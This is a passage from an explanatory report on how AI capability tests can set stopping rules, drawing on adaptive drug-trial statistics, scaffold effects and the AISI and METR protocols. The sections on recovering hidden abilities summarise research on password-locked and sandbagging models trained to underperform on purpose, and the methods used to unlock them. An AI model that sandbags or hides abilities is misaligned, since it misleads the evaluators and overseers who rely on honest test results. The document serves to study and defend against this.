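Under both methods, a sponsor that finishes with a Z of 1.9 normally can't enrol another 50 patients to see if they help, because it has used up its error allowance. A newer approach makes this possible with e-values. An e-value is a number, zero or above, that summarises a batch of data and averages at most 1 if the drug is useless. Statisticians multiply the e-values of successive batches and declare success if the product ever reaches 40, which is 1 divided by 0.025. If the drug is useless, the chance that the product ever reaches 40 is at most 2.5 percent, however long the trial goes on.

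You can think of such a trial as a bet against the drug being useless. Suppose investigators enrol patients in pairs and give the drug to one of each pair. They start with a stake of 1 and multiply it by 1.4 whenever the treated patient does better and by 0.6 whenever the untreated patient does. If the drug is useless, each outcome happens half the time and the average multiplier is 1, so the investigators can't expect to make money. After 20 pairs with 17 wins, the stake is about 66 and the trial succeeds. With 16 wins it is only about 28, but the investigators can go on, and two more wins in a row would bring it to about 55.

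The freedom to change course reduces power somewhat. In an ordinary test fixed at 20 pairs, 15 wins would have been enough. Brannath and Fischer show that any conditional error test can be rewritten as a product of e-values, and vice versa. In practice, people usually design adaptive trials to use the whole 2.5 percent error rate, but they use e-values to keep some of it in reserve so that the study can continue. That could suit an AI tester, who often doesn't know how many rounds of elicitation she will need.

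### Several doses

Testing several doses also raises the error rate, because each dose is another chance for a false positive. Two independent tests at 2.5 percent give a 4.9 percent chance of at least one false positive, and five give 11.9 percent. Adaptive trials usually control this with closed testing. To claim that dose A works, the sponsor must reject the hypothesis that A is useless and also every joint hypothesis that includes A, such as "A and B are both useless". With three doses, each claim requires four tests.

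The extra tests work because any false claim requires rejecting one particular true hypothesis, which happens at most 2.5 percent of the time. If A and B are both useless, that hypothesis is the joint one, which the sponsor must reject before claiming that either works. If only B is useless, it is the hypothesis about B.

Closed testing can be used with combination tests. Suppose the first stage gives p-values of 0.10 for dose A and 0.30 for dose B. For the joint hypothesis, a simple method is to double the smaller p-value, giving 0.20. The sponsor drops B, and new patients on A give a p-value of 0.02, which applies to both the hypothesis for A and the joint hypothesis since only A is left.

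| | A is useless | A and B are both useless |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage p-value (as Z) | 0.10 (1.28) | 0.20 (0.84) |
| Second-stage p-value (as Z) | 0.02 (2.05) | 0.02 (2.05) |
| Combined Z, equal weights | 2.36 | 2.05 |

Both results exceed 1.96, so the sponsor can claim that A works. If the second-stage p-value had been 0.03, the result for the joint hypothesis would have been only about 1.93 and the claim would have failed, although A's own test would have passed easily. The sponsor faces this stricter standard because the trial started with two doses. The standard is the same whatever the reason for dropping B, so the sponsor can drop B because of side effects, or keep the dose that did worse.

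Jobjörnsson and colleagues tried the method on data from an existing experiment in which agricultural students ran an imaginary farm under different schemes to reduce fertiliser use. They compared two of the schemes with a third that served as the control. They found a difference with 80 players in all when they dropped the weaker scheme about halfway, but none with up to 90 players when they did no interim analysis. This is only one data set, but in their simulations with two treatments, dropping the weaker one also did better than having no interim analysis. Doing an interim analysis and then keeping both treatments did worse, because the test still had to be corrected for the interim analysis, which had brought no benefit.

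*An Adaptive Phase II Trial Design for Dose Selection and Addition* (2026) describes a trial for infections with microfilariae, the larvae of certain parasitic worms, in which the sponsor may add a dose at the second stage. The closed test covers three hypotheses, including one for a dose that patients may not receive until that stage. This is the closest equivalent in drug trials to a tester adding a new scaffold halfway through, though the statisticians have already accounted for the dose in the analysis.

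### Why each stage needs its own patients

All of these methods rely on one condition: if the drug is useless, the chance of a second-stage p-value below 0.05 must be at most 5 percent whatever the first stage showed, and likewise for every other threshold. A second stage made up only of new patients meets this condition, but one that includes patients who enrolled before the interim analysis and finish after it may not.

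Suppose a trial measures blood pressure after 12 weeks of treatment. At the interim analysis, 40 patients are six weeks in, and by luck those on the drug are doing well. If their final results count towards the second stage, a sponsor who has seen the six-week readings can keep that stage small so that these 40 make up most of it. Z₂ will then tend to be high even if the drug is useless, and fixed weights won't prevent this. The problem is worse in the survival trials described earlier, because patients may stay in them for years.

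One solution is to sort patients by when they enrolled. All results from patients who joined before the interim analysis count toward the first stage, even results that come in later. The ICH accepts this if the sponsor also fixes in advance either the length of follow-up or the number of events, such as deaths, for each stage.

In a capability test, tasks take the place of patients. A tester who runs a model on 100 tasks, adds a tool because of the results, and runs the same 100 again does not have two separate stages, since the second score depends heavily on the first. To use a combination test, she would need fresh tasks for each round, and good tasks take a lot of work to write.

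### Why write down a rule that nobody has to follow?

With a combination test or the conditional error principle, the Type I error rate stays at 2.5 percent even if the sponsor ignores its own adaptation rule. But the sponsor can't change the analysis, which includes the weights, the first-stage test, the significance level and the list of hypotheses. A capability tester could likewise fix how she will score and combine the rounds and leave open which prompt she will try next. These methods wouldn't keep her from giving up too early, though.

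Regulators still want the rule in writing, partly because many trials use simpler methods that do depend on it. A sponsor that re-estimates its sample size from pooled data can usually analyse the trial in the ordinary way, provided that knowledge of each arm's results did not influence the new size. The FDA reasons that an exact rule makes this easier to believe, particularly when someone on the monitoring committee has seen those results.

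A trial needs a rule for changes set in advance, because a good reason given afterwards doesn't protect the error rate. *Maximum type I error rate inflation from sample size reassessment* describes investigators who change the sample size whenever a change would help and they can find a scientific argument for it, and otherwise keep to the plan. Their arguments may all be sound, but they only look for one when a change would favour the drug, so the error rate rises in those cases and never falls in the others to compensate.

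### What simulation adds

For a simple combination test, theory gives the Type I error rate, so simulation is mostly useful for other questions, such as when to run the interim analysis and how often the trial will pick the better dose. Jobjörnsson and colleagues simulated an experiment with 100 participants and two treatments, one twice as effective as the other. The chance of detecting an effect was just over 50 percent, and it hardly changed whether the interim analysis came after a third of the participants or after nearly 60 percent. A later interim analysis picks the better treatment more often, so they could delay it with almost no loss of power. When the two treatments were nearly equal, however, each delay lowered the chance of success, because the experimenters were using participants to make a choice that hardly mattered.

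More complicated designs may have no formula for the Type I error, so statisticians estimate it by simulation. The 100,000 runs that regulators suggest give a precise estimate, but only for the scenario simulated. The FDA gives the example of a cancer that kills half of patients within six months, in a trial that compares deaths after two years. If the drug is useless, mortality is the same in both arms, but it could be 80 percent or 99 percent, and the error may differ. Doctors might agree that anything below 75 percent is implausible. The statistician would then simulate 75, 80, 85, 90, 95 and 99 percent, and argue that if the error is below 2.5 percent at each, it is probably below that in between too. The FDA thinks 10,000 runs for each scenario might be enough if the simulated rates are closer together and every estimate is below the limit.

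If two-year mortality on placebo then turns out to be 50 percent, the simulations no longer cover the trial's conditions, and the sponsor has to run more simulations after the fact. More runs at the original settings would not have prevented this, because they make an estimate more precise but don't make its assumptions more likely to be true.

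## How much do scaffolding and fine-tuning change a test result?

Changing the scaffold can leave a model's score unchanged or raise it by as much as 80 points out of 100, depending on the model, the task and how bad the old scaffold was. Fine-tuning on a single example has sometimes restored an ability that researchers had trained a model to hide. Testers can't yet predict these gains, so it is hard to write a rule for when to keep looking for them.

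### Two settings on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with a human player. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tests every developer's model with the same simple scaffold, called the Standard harness, so that it can compare the models.

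OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent, and the company's staff read through its attempts to find out why. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI then kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping messages, used compaction, which summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote one-sixth as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

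In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, with retained reasoning and compaction. The table gives the scores, in percent, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* on unpublished games. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

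| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |

Astra's two best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, come from different reasoning settings, so the gap between them isn't purely an effect of the harness. At the same setting, changing the harness made a difference of 36 to 80 points. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 percent. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made the same comparison.

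ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It considers the Standard harness the fair way to compare developers, and the adapter a way to measure how well a model does with the tools its developer built for it. A dangerous capability test is meant to measure a model's upper limit, so it needs a setup closer to the adapter.

The fault OpenAI found is much like the truncated instructions in the earlier practice-network example, and its staff also found it by reading transcripts. But they looked because the score was embarrassingly low, and OpenAI gained from a higher one. A developer would have much less reason to look if its model did surprisingly badly on a test of whether it could help build a weapon.

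### Gains on other tests

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) preregistered a comparison of three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of everyday research tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. The first was ReAct, a simple loop of the kind described earlier. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, all played by the same model. The third had the model write a full plan before it could use any tools. Starace ran five models three times on each of 139 questions. The table shows the difference in percentage points between each model's best and worst scaffold, excluding runs spoiled by a fault in Anthropic's software interface.

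| Model | Level 1 (easier) | Level 2 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Opus scored 56 percent on the harder questions with ReAct and 84 percent with the planner, actor and rater. That 28-point gap shrinks to 14 if the spoiled runs count as failures. ReAct also had slightly different tools from the other two scaffolds, which may explain part of the gap. Comparing the best of three scores with the worst would show a gap of a few points even if the scaffolds were equally good. The gaps of 3 to 6 points may therefore mean very little, but 28 points is too large a gap to explain this way.

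METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own, found almost no effect from replacing its usual simple, general scaffolds with developers' own coding products, which critics had suspected would do better. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared them on the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which a model succeeds half the time. To allow for chance, METR resampled the results many times. Opus 4.5 did better with Anthropic's Claude Code than with the ReAct scaffold in 50.7 percent of the samples, and GPT-5 did better with OpenAI's Codex than with METR's scaffold Triframe in only 14.5 percent. One reason may be that developers build these products for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more, although no user was there to reply.

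Other comparisons also give mixed results:

- Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two coding models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks, and the pass rates for each model differed by 0 to 8 points.
- *Humains-Junior* tried one standard prompt on four models, with 100 questions each. In *Humains-Junior* (2025), GPT-4o's factual accuracy rose from 73.5 to 85.3 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 74.3 to 74.0, though samples this small leave a lot of room for chance.
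- Pimpale and colleagues, whom Starace cites, reported 33 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with little elicitation and 62.2 percent with more, on a benchmark of real software bugs.

The largest gains came from replacing a scaffold that limited the model's performance. METR compared scaffolds that already worked, so it had less to gain. A reported gain of 30 points from elicitation may therefore depend more on the starting scaffold than on the testers' skill. If elicitation added nothing, the testers may have reached the model's limit, or their new scaffold may have had the same fault as the old one.

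### Recovering a hidden ability

An ordinary model's true limit is unknown, so researchers can't tell how close a method has come to it. They get around this by building models with a hidden ability that they can measure. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) took models that could do a task and trained them to do it well only if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the ability without the password and compared the result with the model's score when it had the password.

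The experiments covered programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and multiple-choice questions, mostly with models of about 7 billion parameters, small by current standards. When answers were long, fine-tuning on one good demonstration often recovered most of the model's ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a model learns less from a single letter than from a worked solution. If the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the score usually stayed below the model's full ability no matter how many there were.

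Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers and needs no demonstrations. It recovered most of the locked model's ability in programming but did worse in mathematics, where the model seldom produced a correct answer to reward. This is a problem for tests of dangerous abilities, since testers may have no one who can demonstrate the hardest tasks and may have to rely on reinforcement learning.

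*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) used a larger model than the earlier work and set two teams of researchers against each other. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed on certain tests, and the other had to identify the underperforming ones. Prompting did not reliably bring out the hidden ability, but fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every underperforming model. Fine-tuning also raised the scores of some models that were hiding nothing, which made the underperforming ones harder to identify. This would not be a problem for capability testers, who want the highest score whether or not a model is hiding anything.

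In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues hid abilities in some models by password-locking them and in others by "circuit-breaking", which is training that disrupts the internal activity behind an ability. They then tried to recover the abilities with prompting, prefilling (writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue), activation steering (altering the model's internal activity while it answers) and fine-tuning. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues tested methods on both kinds of model, using versions of Mistral with and without training to follow instructions. The table shows accuracy in percent.

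| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Random noise added to the model's weights | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |

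None of these methods was best for all four models. A tester who tried only worked examples on the circuit-broken base model would have reported 27 percent and missed the 61 percent that prefilling gave. Fine-tuning, which had done well in the other experiments, did worse than both kinds of prompting on the locked models. Its 28 percent on the locked base model is an average of five runs that varied by 17 points either way, so a tester who fine-tuned once could easily have concluded that fine-tuning doesn't work.

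These experiments may make recovering hidden abilities look easier than it usually is, because the models had recently used those abilities in training. An ability that nobody has ever prompted for may be harder to reach. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained tiny models with the lock in place from the start, unlocking them took two to four times as much data. The experiments also did not measure what a model could do with tools or a scaffold, so a tester would have to measure that separately.

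### Do gains shrink with effort?

The effect of raising the token limit varies between tests. According to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), models released since November 2025 can make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than testers of hacking ability usually allow. The models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the limit added about the same number of points to the success rate. But when METR gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code on its own tasks, the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

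Under the stopping rule proposed earlier, a tester stops after two rounds that each add less than five points, so the result can depend on how much she raises the token limit each round. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. If the gains are steady, that is about 5.4 points for each doubling. A tester who doubles the limit every round would gain more than five points each time and would still be going at 50 million tokens. A tester who raises it by half would gain only about 3 points a round, stop after two rounds, and report about 11 percent. Both would have followed the rule, so the plan also has to fix the size of each step.

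The rule can also fail when the tester keeps making one kind of change. Suppose she tests Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness, starting at low reasoning effort and raising it one level per round. Astra's score goes from 17.5 to 38.6, 54.8, 59.3 and 62.7. The last two gains are below five points, so she stops. If she had changed the harness instead, the score would have risen another 36 points. A plan should therefore list the kinds of change a tester has to try, such as prompts, memory, tools, token limits and fine-tuning, and apply the stopping rule to each one separately.

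### Do gains carry over to other models and tasks?

Gains from scaffolds often don't carry over to other models. The AI Security Institute calls current elicitation methods "poorly transferable across models and tasks". In Starace's experiment, a scaffold with a planner, actor and rater clearly beat ReAct on the harder questions for all three Claude models, but not for Gemini or GPT-5.5. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. This was true of the Claude models on the easier questions, but on the harder ones Opus, the most capable, gained the most from the scaffold. Making a plan first hurt Haiku so much on the easier questions that it got only 22.6 percent right.

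Gundlach, Brown and colleagues looked at 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs models in more than one scaffold and records accuracy and cost. On GAIA, switching from a general scaffold to a specialist one helped some models and hurt others. On a benchmark of scientific programming tasks, a scaffold that has the model debug its own code made every model more accurate and cheaper to run. After allowing for benchmark and price, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model. This result depends on which scaffolds the leaderboard included, so it doesn't mean that scaffolds matter more in general. The data also can't show whether scaffolds have improved over time.

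When Greenblatt and colleagues made a model hide its abilities in both mathematics and programming, fine-tuning on demonstrations from one raised its score in the other. But training on a subject where the model had never hidden anything did little to recover the ability it was hiding. Taylor and colleagues likewise found that demonstrations from tests on which a model was already doing its best failed to restore its performance on the others. These results suggest that a tester can't count on a gain from training on harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous one, and that she should include at least one demonstration of the dangerous task itself if she safely can.

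A tester therefore can't evaluate a new model just by running it once with the scaffold that worked best for last year's model. She can start from that scaffold, but she has to search again for the best one. A fixed list of methods is probably more useful than a fixed set-up, because the list will still apply when a different method on it works best.

### Does the order of methods matter?

The order in which a tester tries changes matters if they stop after a few failures, because a change that does nothing alone may help a lot when combined with another. Raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to maximum added 0.6 points with the Provider Adapter in place and 45 points in the Standard harness. A tester who fixed the memory first would have concluded that reasoning effort hardly matters, while one who raised reasoning effort first would have thought it accounted for most of the improvement.

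Niyigaba and colleagues found a similar effect with models they had told to answer badly. Five worked examples raised the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B on general knowledge questions by only 3.5 points, to 20 percent. The same examples raised accuracy by about 31 points when the researchers also switched off some of the model's attention heads, the parts that pass information between words. They chose the heads whose connections to other heads had weakened most when the model was underperforming. Switching off heads at random often lowered the score. A tester who ruled out worked examples after the 3.5-point gain would have missed the combination.

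None of these researchers tried the same methods in different orders, so there is no measurement of how much the order matters. A tester can limit the risk by retrying the failed methods at the end, in the best set-up she has found. This adds one run for each discarded method, far fewer than testing every combination would take.

### What elicitation costs

Better elicitation does not always cost more. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra's run cost about $17,000 in the Provider Adapter and $26,000 in the Standard harness, because a model that retains its plans doesn't have to regenerate them. In Starace's experiment, Gemini with a plan written first was the most accurate combination on the harder questions and also the cheapest, at 23 cents per correct answer, compared with $1.20 for the most expensive. Vats and Golev found that the scaffold could change tokens per solved task by up to 40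 times, but the pass rate by only a few points. Gundlach and colleagues found cases where a specialist scaffold matched the accuracy of a general one for about a hundredth of the price.

Long attempts cost more. AISI paid about $10 on average for an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens, and less than $60 for the most expensive one. At the average price, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000, and the tester would pay that again for every change she wanted to measure in full.

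AISI suggests finding the token limit with the lowest cost per success, because tokens beyond it increasingly go to attempts that have already gone wrong. This is a sensible way to save money, but a test meant to measure an upper limit should go past it, since an attacker who needs to break into only one network may be willing to pay more for a success.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to put all of these methods on a single scale in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They estimated how much more training computation a model would need to get the same improvement. If a new prompt raised a model's score from 40 to 50 percent, and the model would otherwise need eight times the training computation to reach 50, the prompt would be worth a factor of eight. Most of the methods they surveyed were worth more than a factor of 5, and some more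 than 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. The AI Security Institute's range of 5 to 20 is in line with this estimate, but Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and were writing about the models of 2023. A single factor also can't describe a scaffold that helps one model and hurts another.

There is much less information about staff time. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original study of time horizons, and less on the rest. In the main game that Taylor and colleagues ran, the team looking for hidden abilities had 160 person-hours to examine five models without training them, and another 80 once it could use fine-tuning. Neither source includes data on how scores rose with more hours. A tester who promises 80 hours of elicitation therefore can't use published data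 to say how many points another 80 might have added.

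## Do AI testing protocols say in advance when to try harder?

Most AI testing protocols don't specify in advance when to try harder. Some tell testers to record a plan, fix obvious faults and make a serious effort, but these usually leave testers to decide whether a low score calls for more work. The main exception is a set of guidelines from METR (2024), which state what kinds of failure testers have to fix and when they may stop.

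### Registering a plan that may change

In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues set out a six-phase procedure for preregistering and reporting tests of AI systems. They modelled it on a standard method for data-mining projects and wrote it mainly for small and medium-sized teams that have no established routine.

| Phase | What the evaluators do |
|---|---|
| 1. Goals and objectives | State why they are testing the system and what would count as success |
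| 2. Evaluation design | Choose a method, justify the choice, and decide how to analyse the data |
| 3. Project plan | Set a timeline and resources, then register everything so far in a time-stamped repository |
| 4. Data collection | Run pilot tests, adjust the protocol if they reveal problems, document the changes, and run the full test |
| 5. Data analysis | Explore the data, adjust the analysis for unexpected patterns, and carry it out |
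| 6. Conclusions and review | Write a final report that explains any departure from the registered plan |

Evaluators can make the registration public or share it only with a review board. They can also go back to any earlier phase. Carro and colleagues describe the goals, design and plan as "not carved in stone, but pre-registered".

A drug regulator would regard most of these changes as unplanned, because the sponsor of an adaptive trial specifies changes before anyone compares the arms, whereas evaluators using PREP-Eval explain them afterwards. Suppose an evaluator registers a test with three prompts, sees a score of 10 percent in the pilot, and adds a web browser. Her final report will include this change and her reason for it. But she would have followed her plan if she had left the browser out and reported 10 percent. PREP-Eval helps against selective reporting by making changes visible,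 but it doesn't require evaluators to make any.

Carro and colleagues illustrate the protocol with six cases, including an attempt to make GPT-3 produce false statements and a choice between two face-recognition systems. Five are existing studies that they fitted to the protocol, and the sixth is hypothetical. The cases suggest that the template suits many kinds of evaluation, but they can't show whether registering a plan beforehand changes what evaluators do. A team might also finish a study and then register it as if it were new. To discourage this, Carro and colleagues suggest letting reviewers require small changes to the plan, which a team can't make to a study it has already run.

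Vaccaro's template for preregistering behavioural experiments with AI agents requires more detail. Researchers record the exact model version, the full prompts, the limits on tokens and retries, and what they will do when a model refuses to answer. They also disclose how many prompts they tried before registering, since they may have chosen the final one because it gave the result they expected.

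Her template also allows experiments in stages. In her example, if the model gets less than 20 percent right in a pilot, the researchers help it by adding 500 tokens of context, and if it gets more than 90 percent right, they switch to harder questions from a reserve set. Both are adaptation rules in the regulators' sense, and the researchers have to write them before the pilot.

Unlike a capability tester, Vaccaro wants questions that are neither too hard nor too easy to reveal an effect, so her rule also makes the questions harder for a model that does well. A capability tester would keep only the part that adds context for a model that does poorly. The tester would also need a rule for what to do if the model still scored below 20 percent with the extra context, which Vaccaro's example doesn't include.

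Some economists doubt that preregistration is worth the trouble when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need it most. She concedes that a dishonest researcher could search first, register the version that worked, and lie about the pilots. This trick matters less in a capability test, where testers are supposed to search for the best set-up on development tasks and then freeze it, provided that they measure the result on held-out tasks.

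Applying preregistration to AI testing raises a more serious problem. Preregistered studies in psychology tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies, which Vaccaro takes as early evidence that preregistration reduces bias. In a dangerous capability test, a null result means the testers found no danger, which is the result the developer wants. If preregistered capability tests also produced more null results, it would be hard to tell whether the testers had become more honest or had just stopped looking sooner.

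One of Vaccaro's suggestions would reduce this risk. Researchers can register a set of models, prompts and settings, along with a rule for combining the results, such as reporting the worst case. For a dangerous ability, the worst case is the highest score, so a tester could commit to trying 50 combinations of prompt and tool and reporting the highest score. That would set the amount of testing in advance, though a combination the tester didn't try might be the one that brings out the ability.

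Some testers already preregister. Carro and colleagues cite a 2024 statement by the UK's AI Security Institute that it preregisters to speed up its evaluations while maintaining their quality. Starace's comparison of scaffolds on GAIA, described earlier, was also preregistered, as was the protocol frozen before the release of Grok 4.20. Neither study was a search for a model's upper limit.

### The AI Security Institute's checklist

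The AI Security Institute published a summary of its protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025, after two months of work to make its teams' methods consistent. As part of the experimental design, researchers measure a baseline score before adding anything, so that they can tell how much each addition contributes. They also name the type of analysis, run a pilot study, and check that the test data have not leaked into the data they use to improve the set-up.

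The rest concerns what the AI Security Institute calls craftsmanship. Researchers look for egregious failures and fix them, make sure the model has suitable tools, and try every prompting technique that might help. They report failed attempts as well as successful ones so that colleagues don't repeat them. The Institute treats some of this, particularly the more intuitive parts, as evolving norms and has a working group to develop them.

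Two teams told to "exhaust" the techniques could stop at very different points, because nobody has a complete list of techniques. The Institute's summary doesn't mention a score, or a gain since the last attempt, that would require another round. The baseline would make such a rule easy to add. A tester who has a baseline of 10 percent and reaches 18 percent with a new prompt knows that the prompt added eight points, which is the figure she would need for a rule about when to continue.

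The Institute also points out that attackers differ in how well they can draw out a model's abilities, how much they know about the subject, and how much computation they can afford. A tester could use these differences to decide how hard to try. If she is worried about a criminal group that could spend $50,000 and three months on a model, she could commit beforehand to spending at least that much money and time herself. She would then have a reason for her budget that did not depend on the score, though she would have to estimate what the group could do with the money.

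### METR's rule for fixing failures

METR's guidelines are more specific. They are meant to help testers estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without doing all of that work. They accompany an example protocol for testing whether a model can carry out harmful tasks on its own.

The tester begins with basic fine-tuning so that the model follows instructions, uses tools and pursues a goal over many steps. She also gives it at least a command line, room to reason before it acts, and a way to handle tasks that exceed its context window. Then she runs it on the development tasks, reviews the results and sorts the failures into three kinds.

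| Kind of failure | Example | On the development tasks | On the held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses on ethical grounds, or the software cuts off its instructions | Fix all of them | Fix and run again, or count as a success |
| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix, or decide to correct by hand wherever it appears | Count as a failure, unless she decided to correct it by hand |
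| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Try in good faith to improve | Count as a failure |

A failure is spurious if a small repair removes it on nearly any task. According to METR, an attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject should be able to spot a spurious bad habit, and the habit should usually err in the same direction. For instance, if a model always underestimates a task's difficulty, a little training can probably correct it. If it sometimes overestimates the difficulty and sometimes underestimates it, the failure is more likely to be real. When a failure reflects a trade-off, repairing it on one task would cause trouble on others. For example, telling an over-careful model to hurry would save tokens, but it might then miss mistakes on other tasks.

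The tester repeats this process until she has fixed every spurious failure and has either addressed all the major types of failure or addressed the five most important causes and found that new ones keep appearing.

Suppose a model fails 40 development tasks. It refuses 12, receives cut-off instructions in 9, loses track of earlier information in 7, checks too carefully in 5, picks the wrong tool in 4 and misunderstands encryption in 3. The tester has to fix the refusals and the cut-off instructions, which account for 21 of the failures, and work on the next three causes. If new types of failure then appear, she may stop without working on encryption. If the model refuses one of the held-out tasks, she can't count that as a failure.

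METR specifies which failures a tester must deal with and leaves her to find the remedy. This is the closest these protocols come to an adaptation rule, because a particular kind of result leads to a particular response. It also addresses the complaint that a tester can't list her changes in advance. The requirement doesn't depend on the size of the last gain, so she can't stop just because two attempts in a row added little.

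The tester still has to judge what kind of failure she is looking at, and a developer that wants a low score has a reason to call spurious failures real. METR suggests that a third party can check these judgments by reading the transcripts of the held-out runs. Each run that counts as a failure needs a summary of what went wrong, and the reviewer checks that the tester either tried to fix the problem or had a permitted reason for leaving it. If the score falls significantly after the tester excludes or repeats some runs, METR treats that as a sign of gaming. A low success rate on easy tasks is another warning, because it may mean the elicitation was poor.

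At the end of testing, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. They don't have to rule out that another team could try 100 ideas and find one that works. Ideally, another team then tries to beat their score to check the declaration.

METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". When it published them, it had not run a full evaluation this way or checked by experiment that the three kinds of failure behave as it expects. The guidelines could fail if many problems that look real have simple fixes, and OpenAI's result on ARC-AGI-3 may be an example. METR lists trouble using information from earlier in a task as an example of a real failure, but GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at each move because the software had discarded its reasoning. A tester who looked only at the model's moves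 could have wrongly classified the failure as real and moved on.

### How long to try, and how much to add

The example protocol allows about a month and less than $2 million for an evaluation. In its answers to questions about the protocol, METR (2024) explains that a developer could reasonably pause a deployment for a month, and that ten such evaluations a year would cost $20 million, beyond which the expense might start to be significant for the smallest frontier companies. Besides these practical reasons, METR argues that if a team at the developer can't get much more out of a model in a month, this is moderately good evidence that nobody else will without a large effort. But it adds that the team may have missed an easy trick, or that progress elsewhere may later make improvements much cheaper.

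The protocol also sets a minimum computing budget for each task, equal to twice the cost of paying a person to do it. METR reasoned in 2024 that models made little use of much larger budgets. This no longer holds for hacking tasks, as the previous section described. A plan that fixes a number may need a deadline for reviewing it.

Another rule in the protocol does depend on the result. METR gives the example of a developer that wants to be 95 percent confident that its model is below a threshold. If the confidence interval around the score includes the threshold, the testers rerun all the tasks until the interval lies below it, correcting for the repeated looks at the data. If they can't get the interval below the threshold, they treat the model as above it. This procedure is a trial with planned interim analyses.

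The extra runs average out the luck in a model's attempts, which can be considerable even when the prompt and scaffold stay the same, but they add no elicitation. If the scaffold cuts off half the instructions, five rounds of testing will give a more precise estimate of how well the model does with the other half.

METR deals with what the testers have missed by adding a margin to the score. The protocol sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person, with each level covering tasks about four times longer than those in the one below. The average success rates at all the levels add up to a total, L, which converts into a length of task:

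H = 4^L / 60 hours

A model that always succeeds on tasks of a few minutes, and succeeds 94, 80, 50 and 10 percent of the time at the next four levels, has an L of 3.34 and an H of 1.7 hours. If better scaffolding later raises the last two rates to 80 and 30 percent, L rises by 0.5 and H doubles to 3.4 hours. A developer whose threshold was 3 hours would have been wrong to rely on the first figure. METR therefore asks developers to adjust the score for elicitation or further training that might follow, and to compare the adjusted score with the threshold.

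The protocol doesn't set the size of this margin. METR lists a separate research report that might inform it, and the protocol refers to rough estimates of how much elicitation can add. The only firm figure is a cautious lower limit of one hour for the measured H. Below that limit, METR thinks it unlikely that possessing, using or releasing the model, or scaling it up by a factor of four, would pose more than a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe. Above it, the developer has to decide on the margin.

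Unlike a rule for more elicitation, a margin can cover methods that nobody has invented yet. But it rests on an average, and the gains in the previous section varied widely. A tester who has repaired the spurious failures needs a smaller margin than one who hasn't, so a developer that adopted only the margin from METR's approach, without the repairs, could easily make it too small.

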